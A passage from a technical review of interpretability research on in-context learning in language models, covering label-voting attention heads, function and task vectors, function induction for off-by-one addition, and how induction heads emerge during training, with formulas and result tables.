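where S is the score of the first position in the prompt and r covers everything else. This is the vote from the start of the section with an option to abstain. With constants fitted for each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen on prompts with 12 demonstrations. It also predicted the results with one label per class quite well. On prompts with 18 demonstrations it failed, overestimating the share for more than 90% of heads. One head gave 18% of its attention to matching labels when there were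 six and 19% when there were nine. Adding demonstrations therefore split a nearly fixed amount of attention among more labels, which the simple vote would not predict.

The heads abstain, by attending to the first position instead of a label, largely when no label in the prompt has occurred twice. When four labels were all different, one Qwen head put 91% of its attention on the first position, compared with 21% when two labels occurred twice each. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% with six. Adding the internal signal for repetition to a prompt without repeated labels moved the heads' attention away from the first position. This mechanism controls how readily the heads attend to labels in the prompt as a whole, but has little effect on how they choose between matching and non-matching labels. It is much weaker in Llama, which gave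 a label on 67% of prompts without repetition, compared with 10% for Qwen.

### Order and random labels

Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression cannot explain why the order of demonstrations matters or why random labels often do little harm. The studies of model internals offer partial explanations for both.

Cho and colleagues found that a model's encodings of two texts are more similar when the texts are close together in the prompt, so recent demonstrations get extra weight. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the influence of position from their 12 heads, the preference for recent labels fell by 17%. Gao and Gao also found 24 heads in Qwen that push against the most recent label, and disabling them left the model biased towards it. The sensitivity to order may therefore come from a vote weighted by similarities that partly reflect position, and from other heads that correct for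 this imperfectly.

Random labels do little harm if a model can fall back on what the labels mean. Gao and Gao measured this by giving each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two exchanged. Let M be the difference between the log-probabilities of the label that the demonstrations support and the other label. Then

R = (M_natural + M_exchanged) / 2

P = (M_natural − M_exchanged) / 2

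R is the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the words' meanings. In Qwen3-4B, R was 2.87 and P was 2.52, so the two nearly cancelled when the labels were swapped. With random labels, the demonstrations' effects should mostly cancel each other, leaving P to determine the answer. Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, R grew from 1.07 to 3.90, while P grew from 1.10 to 2.85. R's faster growth could plausibly explain the earlier finding that larger models follow swapped labels more readily.

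Gao and Gao report finding "no step that resembles a gradient update". Their results don't rule out every version of the gradient-descent account, since one step of gradient descent is itself a weighted lookup. But they make the stronger versions less likely for this kind of prompt, because the circuit reads the stored labels without first comparing predictions with them.

### Why similar demonstrations help

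The weighted vote most directly explains why people get better results by choosing demonstrations that resemble the query. Suppose the sharpness is 1, and a prompt has one demonstration with similarity 2 and the right label, plus nine with similarity 0 and the wrong label. The close match gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and the others get 1 each, so the wrong label wins by 9 to 7.4. With three close matches and seven distant ones, the right label gets 76% of the vote. Han and colleagues compare choosing similar demonstrations to using a narrower kernel, which averages over fewer dissimilar cases. By the same reasoning, a wrong label should do more damage on a close demonstration than on a distant one, as Lyu and colleagues found.

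The benefit of further demonstrations should also level off. Cho and colleagues projected label positions into the space where one head compares them. Adding a second demonstration changed the attention pattern considerably, but adding a sixteenth barely changed it. A new demonstration usually lands among the existing ones, so it seldom changes which label's demonstrations are nearest the input.

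### Answers that no demonstration contains

A label that isn't in the prompt gets no votes, however similar the query is to the examples. In the kitten prompt, "Hund" and "Katze" can split the vote, but "Kätzchen" gets nothing. The same limit applies to numerical outputs. If the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the query is 5, a normalised vote gives a weighted average of 2 and 4, which can't exceed 4. One step of gradient descent with η = 0.2 gives 0.2 × (2 × 5 + 4 × 10) = 10, the right answer for doubling. Fitting a function can therefore produce outputs beyond the labels in the prompt, at least when the outputs are numbers and the rule is simple.

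Language models often give answers that were not in the prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions followed by the words they define, then asked for the word that fits a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B was right 74.6% of the time with one demonstration and 88.0% with 24. The concepts came from a set of 1,854, so the demonstrations would rarely include the answer by chance. With one demonstration, a vote among the demonstrations could only return that demonstration's word.

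Xu and colleagues then ran separate tests in which they corrupted the demonstrations' descriptions, the demonstrations' words, or the query's description. To see what the model needed, they restored the internal state at the end of the prompt only along a set of directions that had stayed stable from the middle layers onwards. The table gives the largest share of the lost log-probability that this recovered with 24 demonstrations.

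| Corrupted part of the prompt | Loss recovered | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 90.9% | about 40 of 80 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 87.8% | about 40 of 80 |
| Description in the query | 98.2% | about 42 of 80 |

Restoring random directions recovered much less, so by the middle of the model, the state at the final position already combines the information the model needs from the demonstrations and the query. Many of the same heads, mainly in layers 17 to 40, mattered whether the descriptions or the words were corrupted. Later heads attended more to the query. Information from the query also remained recoverable into later layers, with 82.2% recoverable at layer 78.

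The experiment doesn't establish on its own that the model reads the demonstrations first and the query afterwards, because restoring a state shows only that the state contains the necessary information. That order would be consistent with a model that works out the task and then applies it. Removing the same directions made the right word less likely but didn't reduce its probability to zero, so the model also had other ways to produce it.

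*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the task from the answer. Tang and colleagues start from linear regression and suppose that related tasks differ in only a few directions, so the weights are w = Uβ, where β has far fewer entries than w. The demonstrations then only have to determine β. If language models work similarly, a small part of their internal state should carry the task. To test this, Tang and colleagues corrupted prompts about factual relations, then restored 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B's residual stream. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Inserting the state for a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation.

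Tang and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't show how a transformer does the computation, and a compact representation of a relation could arise without any regression. But the swap is hard to explain as a vote among labels, because it changes which relation the model applies to the query.

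## Function vectors and task inference

If a small part of a model's internal state carries the task, researchers should be able to take it from one prompt and use it in another. Two groups did this at about the same time. Todd and colleagues called the result a function vector, and Hendel and colleagues called theirs a task vector. For instance, such a vector can make a model give antonyms when the prompt has no demonstrations and doesn't state the task.

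### Extracting and injecting a vector

To build a function vector, researchers first look for the attention heads that carry information about the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) illustrates the method with antonyms. The clean prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and the correct completion is "dirty". The corrupted prompt is "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so the inputs no longer relate consistently to the outputs.

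Let ā_k be the output of head k at the last token, averaged over many clean prompts for the same task. The experimenter inserts ā_k into a run on a corrupted prompt p̃ and measures how much more likely the right answer y becomes:

CIE(k) = P(y | p̃, with head k's output set to ā_k) − P(y | p̃)

This is the head's causal indirect effect. If "dirty" had a probability of 2% before the change and 12% after it, the effect would be 0.10. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives each head a score. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, the set A:

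v = Σ_{k∈A} ā_k

The experimenter then adds it, sometimes with a scaling factor α, to the residual stream x_ℓ at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations:

x_ℓ ← x_ℓ + α v

Hendel and colleagues take the whole residual stream state at the final arrow of a prompt with demonstrations, without selecting any heads, and use it to replace the state at the arrow in another prompt. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, point out that replacing a state, unlike adding a vector, can erase what earlier layers computed.

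A function vector is an average over clean prompts with different demonstrations and queries, so any one answer, such as "Katze", should contribute little to it. If a vector for German translation makes a model answer "Kätzchen" for "kitten", the model can't have copied that word from a demonstration.

Task vectors and function vectors can have a large effect on performance. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on translation. The model scored 1.6% without demonstrations, 53.1% with a task vector, 64.1% with a function vector and 71.1% with eight demonstrations.

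Other ways of choosing the heads also work. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimated what each head would typically output for the tokens in a prompt, then chose the heads whose outputs deviated most from this estimate. Injecting the deviations transferred tasks about as accurately as function vectors from the usual procedure, and finding the heads took only one run of the model.

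### Are these heads necessary?

A vector that can trigger a task might matter little when the prompt has demonstrations, because the model could then use a different mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt tested this by separately ablating induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 45 tasks.

Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. This partly reconciles the result with the earlier case for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues relied on the token-loss difference.

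Yin and Steinhardt also gave the models prompts with shuffled labels and added the function vector about a third of the way through the layers. In most models, this recovered most of their accuracy with correct demonstrations. Pythia-2.8B was the exception, possibly because its heads work with unusually short vectors for a model of its size. The heads' function vector scores showed no clear trend with model size, so stronger heads don't explain why disabling them did more harm in larger models.

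Many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but they don't seem to rely on induction afterward. Disabling function vector heads with low induction scores also hurt accuracy substantially, which is hard to explain if the heads work by combining induction with something else.

These findings are harder to reconcile with those of Crosbie and Shutova, who greatly reduced the benefit of demonstrations in Llama-3-8B by disabling the 1% or 3% of heads that ranked highest for induction. They may have accidentally disabled some function vector heads too. But in Yin and Steinhardt's models, most function vector heads are near the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. If they rank no higher in Llama-3-8B, most of them would not have been disabled.

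The choice of tasks may explain more of the difference, since some of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks used arbitrary labels that a model can only learn from the prompt. Repeating their tests while leaving the function vector heads intact would show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

### Carrying "+1" instead of a token

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied addition in which every answer is one too high. After 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the right continuation of "3+3=" is 7. They gave six models 100 prompts with numbers up to 999, in which no demonstration had the same answer as the query. All six models learned the task to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations.

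To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2-9B, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a changed state affect only chosen parts of the model. They ran the model on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums, then moved states from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. If F is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect of a patch is

r = [F(patched) − F(off-by-one)] / [F(off-by-one) − F(ordinary)]

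A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and −100% means the model returned fully to ordinary addition. For example, if F is −4 after off-by-one sums and 6 after ordinary ones, a patch that raises F from −4 to −1.3 would score −27%. Patching one important head in layer 39 gives this score.

The search found three groups of heads. Previous-token heads attend from the answer in each demonstration to the equals sign just before it. Function induction heads, as Ye and colleagues call them, attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the demonstrations. Consolidation heads in the last two layers seem to combine the results. The first two groups are arranged like the two-layer copying circuit, but they carry an operation instead of a token.

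Ye and colleagues propose that the model predicts "2" at the first equals sign, before it processes "3". In their account, the previous-token heads record the discrepancy at the position of "3", and the function induction heads retrieve it. The patching results support this route, but they don't directly show that the model stores a difference between the expected and actual answers.

Replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on prompts that demonstrate ordinary addition reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%. The model answered every problem with the ordinary sum instead. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. This kind of replacement is a stronger intervention than mean ablation, because the new outputs may actively favour ordinary addition.

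A further experiment gives better evidence that the heads carry an operation. On prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which call for 3, the experimenters added the outputs of nine heads and tracked the logits of all ten digits. For an input x, one head promoted x + 1, one suppressed x, another suppressed x − 1, and another promoted all digits greater than x. Together, the heads' effects amounted to adding 1, so no single head had to supply the complete operation.

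The same three groups appeared in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, though the consolidation heads were less distinct in Mistral. Ye and colleagues also report that models reuse the mechanism for base-8 addition, the Caesar cipher and multiple-choice questions with shifted answers. One weakness is that they searched for the heads using prompts with four demonstrations, on which Gemma was right only 33% of the time. They used 16 demonstrations for the later tests.

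In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads become active when a task adds a step to a familiar calculation. If so, disabling the standard function vector heads may not remove every way the model has of representing a task.

### How demonstrations add up

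A function vector averaged over many prompts can't show what each demonstration contributed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate vector for each prompt. To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, they let the final token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and called the result v_i. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

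v ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i

The weights depend on a demonstration's position but are the same for every prompt in a batch. The fitted vectors closely matched the actual ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and an average R² of at least 0.875. Injecting the fitted vectors recovered most of the effect of the actual ones. The main results are for Gemma-2-2B with three, five or ten demonstrations.

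A simple sum might seem too crude for working out a rule, but Bayesian inference over a set of known tasks also takes this form. If the demonstrations are independent given the task t, then

log p(t | demonstrations) = log p(t) + Σ_i log p(demonstration i | t) + constant

Suppose the possible tasks are putting a verb into the past tense and repeating it. "Cut → cut" fits both, so it does little to distinguish them, but "go → went" rules out repetition. An additive vector could accumulate such evidence about the task, so additivity is no argument against task inference. The close fit doesn't show that the vectors represent probabilities.

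Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads attend more to informative demonstrations. They made prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one task. In one past-tense test, the three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten received 61% of the attention to demonstrations, compared with the 30% expected from an even split. When the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, the share fell to 32%.

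Demonstrations therefore seem to affect how much weight later demonstrations get. In some other tasks, the heads attended more to unambiguous demonstrations even without this exchange. On ordinary prompts, where every demonstration showed the task clearly, position mattered most, and the heads attended more to recent demonstrations.

Letting the demonstrations exchange information can change both where the heads attend and what they read there. To separate these effects, the experimenters took the query and key vectors from either version of the model, paired them with the value vectors from either version, and measured the accuracy of the injected vector for all four combinations. They then used the two-factor Shapley formula to divide the gain in accuracy between the two effects. The exchange helped mainly by changing the attention. Its effect through the value vectors was less consistent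 and sometimes harmful.

For most of the tasks Wang and colleagues tested, the heads seem to weight a demonstration by how clearly it identifies the task rather than by its similarity to the query. Replacing the query in an ambiguous prompt mostly changed how much attention the heads gave to the demonstrations as a whole. Replacing the demonstrations with ones from another task had more effect on which demonstrations the heads attended to most, except in capitalisation tasks, where the query had more influence.

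In 2025, Kharlapenko and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study how a model builds such a task representation. A few learned features could approximate a task vector in Gemma-1 2B. Some features were active where a demonstration had just completed a task, and others where the model was about to do the task itself. Adding features of the second kind could trigger the task without demonstrations. These results support the view that the model represents the task as well as the answer. But sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text are likely to learn features for common tasks, such as translation, so the results are weaker evidence about how a model handles a new rule.

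### Heads that oppose the right answer

Not every head that responds to the task supports the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers with labels and asked for the label of a fifth pair:

> 3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

Here, A means that the sum is greater than 7. Other rules in the same family depended on how one number compared with 3 or on whether the two numbers were equal. Rules in a second family depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

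Wang kept the query fixed, changed the rule in the demonstrations, and measured whether each head pushed the model towards the right label. He called the heads that supported the right label writers and those that opposed it cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, he counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, including some heads that he counted in both families. He then set these heads' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per combination.

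| Rule family and model | Intact | Writers disabled | Cancellers disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, Pythia-410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Comparison, Pythia-1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparison, Pythia-1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Divisibility, Pythia-410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Divisibility, Pythia-1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
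| Divisibility, Pythia-1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Disabling the cancellers improved accuracy every time. In Pythia-410M on the comparison rules, disabling the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25 nats, disabling the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and disabling both left it unchanged. A researcher who disabled both groups of heads at once could wrongly conclude that they did nothing.

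These accuracies are low, though. If all number pairs and rules are equally likely, a model that always answered with the label for "no" would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on divisibility. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy by making the model favour one label, without helping it follow the rule. This is a serious possibility because replacing the writers' outputs with their averages (mean ablation) raised accuracy on all three divisibility tests. The original classification of the heads is less vulnerable to this problem because it depended on how the model responded to a change of rule.

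Cancellers also don't oppose the right answer on every task. The group that opposed it on the comparison rules supported it when Pythia-410M had to give antonyms, and disabling the group lowered the answer's logit by 1.56. Wang chose the heads by their sensitivity to the demonstrations' labels, not by the standard function vector procedure, so it is unclear how many would qualify as function vector heads.

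### The same task in another format

If function vectors represented abstract rules, prompts that use the same rule should produce similar vectors, even when their format or language differs. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language, and as English multiple-choice questions. They extracted the vectors from two Llama-3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

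Function vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, even for the same relation. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The format therefore accounted for much more of the vector than the relation did.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. It encodes a relation between words, whereas the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues carry the meaning of a word. In all four models, the top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

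To compare the vectors, the experimenters used prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two translations into French. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the beginning of the French translation, "salé", a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most when the experimenters added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
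|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| English multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet" and "mild". So the function vector from French prompts transferred the language along with the relation, while the one from multiple-choice questions mainly transferred the way an answer begins. Concept vectors were more consistent, but they usually had smaller effects on the right answer, and almost no effect on prompts with no demonstrations.

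This weakens the idea that in-context learning depends on one abstract representation of the rule. The model has a fairly abstract representation of the relation, but the heads that most strongly affect its answers represent something closer to "write an English antonym after the arrow". The model could still infer the relation first and then combine it with the format.

### When one vector is not enough

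Yanaka and Yamamoto used negated sentences to probe the limits of function vectors. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation cue is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". They tested the vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B only on sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so a failure couldn't just mean that the task was too hard.

In the best layers, the vectors for finding the cue reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope, they reached between 0% and 50%. This may be because the scope usually has several words, but the vectors also worked poorly when the model only had to give the scope's last word. Finding the cue may also be too easy to reveal much about negation, because a simple heuristic did as well as either model with ten demonstrations.

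Xiong and colleagues found similar failures on tasks that depend on the whole input, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates from it. Their alternative, the task operator, starts from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let u be the head's output with the demonstrations in the prompt, and u′ its output when it can't attend to them. Then

u = w u′ + b

where w is the share of attention that stays on other tokens, and b is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If 30% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, w is 0.7.

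This equation follows from the definition of attention, so it is true for every head and prompt, but it doesn't show whether w and b can stay fixed when the query changes. To test this, Xiong and colleagues averaged them over 32 queries with the same eight demonstrations, then applied the averages to new queries without demonstrations. They did this in every layer, for the input, the output and the fixed text of the prompt.

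| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, capitals | 0% | 88.3% | 50.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversal | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, duplicates | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, capitals | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reversal | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
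| Qwen3-8B, duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

Single vectors did much worse than demonstrations on reversal. The success of the task operator suggests that most of the information the model uses from demonstrations can stay the same across queries, as long as the intervention is applied in enough places, so the need to process the demonstrations again for each query doesn't seem to explain the gap. In Qwen3-4B, applying the operator only to the fixed text of the prompt lowered accuracy on reversal from 39.1% to 7.8% but made no difference to translation.

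Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to multiplying by w as well as adding b. When they used only w or only b on the fixed text in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on all the word and sequence tasks fell to zero. However, an ordinary function vector, which is purely additive, reached 94.5% on capitals in that model. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about changing every layer at once than about additive vectors in general.

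There is also a theoretical reason to expect additive vectors to fail on some tasks. According to Xiong and colleagues, Dong and colleagues proved in 2026 that these vectors can only produce rank-one predictors. A rank-one matrix has the form abᵀ. Applied to an input x, it gives a(bᵀx), so the output depends on the input only through the single number bᵀx. Reversing a list of three numbers requires a matrix of rank three, because the output must preserve all three numbers. However, real models have nonlinear layers after the injection, and a vector might trigger a procedure that those layers already contain. This could explain why a function vector worked fairly well for removing duplicates in Qwen3-8B.

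### Does a transferred task mean an inferred rule?

A vector that transfers a task is good evidence against copying as the only mechanism, because it can produce answers that no demonstration contains. It is weaker evidence that the model inferred a rule from the demonstrations. The model learned many antonyms and translations in training, so the demonstrations may only have indicated which familiar task to do, and the vector could work like a pointer to that task.

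For classification, the vector may carry even less, perhaps only the set of possible labels. Extracting a vector from prompts with swapped labels would be a better test, because the model would have to apply a mapping that contradicts what it learned in training.

Sometimes the demonstrations mostly show the model what form the answer should take. On GPQA, a test of difficult four-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 17.7% without demonstrations, 33.3% with Xiong and colleagues' task operator and 37.9% with demonstrations. Guessing would give 25%, so the 17.7% probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as the science.

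A model may have inferred the task even when a vector fails. In Qwen3-4B, the function vector for translation scored 0%, while the task vector scored 43.8% and the task operator 67.2%. The model evidently had information about the task that the function vector didn't capture.

Off-by-one addition comes closer to requiring the model to infer a rule, because the model has to combine two operations in an unusual way, although adding 1 is itself familiar. Yang and colleagues' made-up language would be harder, since "many" might require -nak in one prompt and a different ending in the next. Averaging over prompts would lose that mapping, so researchers would have to extract a vector from a single prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for simpler tasks.

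They could then inject the vector into prompts that ask for several different combinations of size and number, with new stems and no examples. If the model always wrote -or-nak, the vector would carry only two endings to copy. If the model wrote the right pair of endings for each request, including a pair that the original prompt never showed, the vector would have to carry the mapping from meanings to endings.

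## When copying and other strategies appear during training

A finished model doesn't show whether one circuit had to exist before another could form. To investigate this, researchers can save a model at many points during training, or change its data and train it again. Olsson and colleagues based part of their case for induction heads on timing, because the heads and most of the in-context learning score appear during the same short drop in loss. Many function vector heads start out as induction heads. OLMo-2-7B stopped following the closest example well before it could combine word endings itself. In each case, the later ability may depend on the earlier development, or it may just take longer to learn.

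### What a model needs before it can copy

A model gains little from reading its prompt if its weights already hold the answer, so the training data have to make the prompt useful. Şahin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study of this by Chan and colleagues as finding that in-context learning emerges from skewed data, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) mentions burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur several times close together, as another property linked to in-context learning. Both properties plausibly favour copying, because the weights can't store much about a rare item, and if the item has just occurred, the earlier occurrence is a good guide to what comes next.

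*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes training a two-layer model without MLP blocks on sequences that show two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again. The model has to give the repeated character's label. The experimenters drew new labels for every sequence, so storing answers in the weights would not help. Early in training, the model learned to copy one of the two labels in the prompt instead of giving any of the five possible labels. It did not yet match the characters, so its accuracy was 50%. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed, and the model also succeeded on characters it had never seen.

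Several heads in the second layer learned induction, although one was enough. The finished model scored about 98% with only its strongest head active, and also about 98% with only that head disabled. When Singh and colleagues trained models with a single active head in the second layer, all the models learned the task, but later. These results support the idea that disabling the strongest induction head often did so little in Saldaña Ulloa's tests because other heads could also perform induction.

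Singh and colleagues investigated why the jump is so sudden by holding parts of the model's internal activity at chosen values throughout training. They identified three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly, and suggest that the jump results from the interaction between these parts. One part copies the chosen label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

### Three numbers that make an induction head

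Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar task mathematically. A prompt contains items a_1 to a_N, each followed by its label b_i, and ends with one of the items again, a_q. All items and labels are random vectors, and the model has two attention layers with one head each. Muşat and colleagues prove that if training starts with all weights at zero and averages over all possible data, the weights never leave a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers mattered by the end. Slightly simplified, these three make the model compute

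weight of item j at label i ∝ exp(α p_i·p_j)

weight of label i at the query ∝ exp(β a_q·r_i)

output = γ Σ_i (weight of label i) b_i

where p_i is a vector for the position of pair i, and r_i is what label i has retrieved from the items. With a large α, each label finds its own item. With a large β, the query finds the label whose item matches, and γ controls how strongly the model outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. Training only these three numbers gave nearly the same loss curve as training all 19, with a slightly earlier drop.

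Muşat and colleagues also prove that the three always emerge in the same order. The formulas suggest that the output step has to start growing first, then the match between items, and finally the retrieval that the match relies on. While γ is zero, the output is zero wherever the heads attend, so changing α or β can't reduce the loss. While β is zero, the model ignores r_i, so changing α can't help either. This order would produce a long plateau even though training keeps changing the weights.

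The time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context makes it about four times as long. That result applies to random vectors and a heavily simplified transformer. Real text contains many short repetitions, which could let a model learn induction on easy cases before it needs to search a long context.

Interaction between parts may not be the only cause of the jump. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single head that only has to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. Leaving out scaling factors, they describe its attention pattern as

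G = c₁ · (equal attention to every position) + c₂ · (attention to the previous position)

and calculate which values of c₁ and c₂ are most probable for a given amount of training data. With ordinary softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped from nearly equal attention to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences. Two separate solutions compete, and the better one changes abruptly as the data increase. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the previous-token pattern developed gradually. A single head can therefore change suddenly without waiting for another one. The theory concerns the amount of data rather than the time spent training on it, although Lavie and colleagues also found the jump in networks they trained with a standard method.

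### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

Random labels force a model to learn something new from every prompt, but natural prompts often resemble text from training. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the model treats the prompt as evidence about which of the patterns it learned in training produced the text, then continues accordingly. If z stands for a possible pattern,

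p(next token | prompt) = Σ_z p(next token | z, prompt) · p(z | prompt)

For the kitten prompt, the demonstrations would raise the probability that the text is an English–German word list, and the model would use its knowledge of such lists to produce "Kätzchen". This is a form of task inference, but it can only select among tasks the model already knows. A function vector that points to a familiar task would fit this account well.

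In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested when a small transformer recognises a known source and when it learns from the prompt alone. Before training, they drew K Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for which of ten states follows which. Every training sequence came from one of these chains. A model could memorise the K tables and use the prompt to recognise the right one, or it could count how often each state had followed the current one in the prompt.

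Suppose there are only two chains, both equally common. In one, B follows A 90% of the time, and in the other, 20%. If B has followed A three times out of three in the prompt, a model that recognises chains assigns a probability of about 99% to the first chain and 89% to B coming next. A model that counts, starting with every probability equally likely, gives B 80%. Recognition needs less evidence, but it fails on new chains. On a new chain where B follows A half the time, counting approaches 50% as the prompt gets longer, while recognition settles on the second chain and predicts 20%.

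Gibson and colleagues compared their model with ideal versions of both strategies, each using the frequencies of either single states or pairs. They then traced the circuits by replacing the signals between components with averages, one connection at a time. The model implemented all four, depending on K and how long it had trained.

| Strategy | With single states | With pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
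| Recognise a known chain | Attention averages over the prompt, and MLP blocks combine the result with the current state to retrieve a table | A head attends to the previous state, the next layer pools the pairs, and MLP blocks retrieve a table |
| Count within the prompt | Attention averages over the prompt, and an MLP block turns the result into a prediction | A head attends to the previous state, and an induction head finds what followed the current one |

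At every K, the model started by counting single states. When K was small, it then learned to recognise chains, gradually moving from single states to pairs. When K was large, it switched abruptly to counting pairs with an induction head. At intermediate K, it learned to count pairs but lost this ability as it memorised the training chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower limit of this intermediate range to a race between the circuits. They suggest that above the upper limit, the model can't store the chains reliably, so it keeps counting.

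Here the copying circuit generalises to new tasks, while task recognition works only for tasks seen in training. This result depends on the task, because counting what followed the current state is the best way to predict a new Markov chain but would not help with "kitten". Both pair strategies also start with a head that attends to the previous state. If two abilities appear just after such a head, they may have developed separately, with each building on that head.

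### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues directly tested whether other abilities need copying by training a model that has little reason to copy, using a method they call HAPAX. The model still reads the full text, but position j doesn't count towards the loss if the pair (x_{j−1}, x_j) has already occurred in the context. For example, once "the Dursleys" has appeared, predicting "Dursleys" after a later "the" doesn't affect the loss.

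At step 5,000, a one-billion-parameter HAPAX model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model with ordinary training. A model trained with the same number of positions ignored at random scored 93.5%. By the end of training, only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads had ever scored above 80% for attending like an induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The HAPAX model also did much worse on most extractive tasks. For instance, it chose the first of three words correctly 19.1% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 94.9% of the time.

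On the 34 abstractive tasks, average accuracy hardly suffered.

| Model and prompts | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, any demonstrations | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1B, right answer absent from the demonstrations | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8B, any demonstrations | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8B, right answer absent from the demonstrations | 18.4% | 30.3% |

When the right answer did not appear in the demonstrations, both one-billion-parameter models began to improve at about the same time. Two more pairs of training runs gave similar results. If strong induction heads had to form suddenly before a model could learn these tasks, the HAPAX model should have learned them late or not at all.

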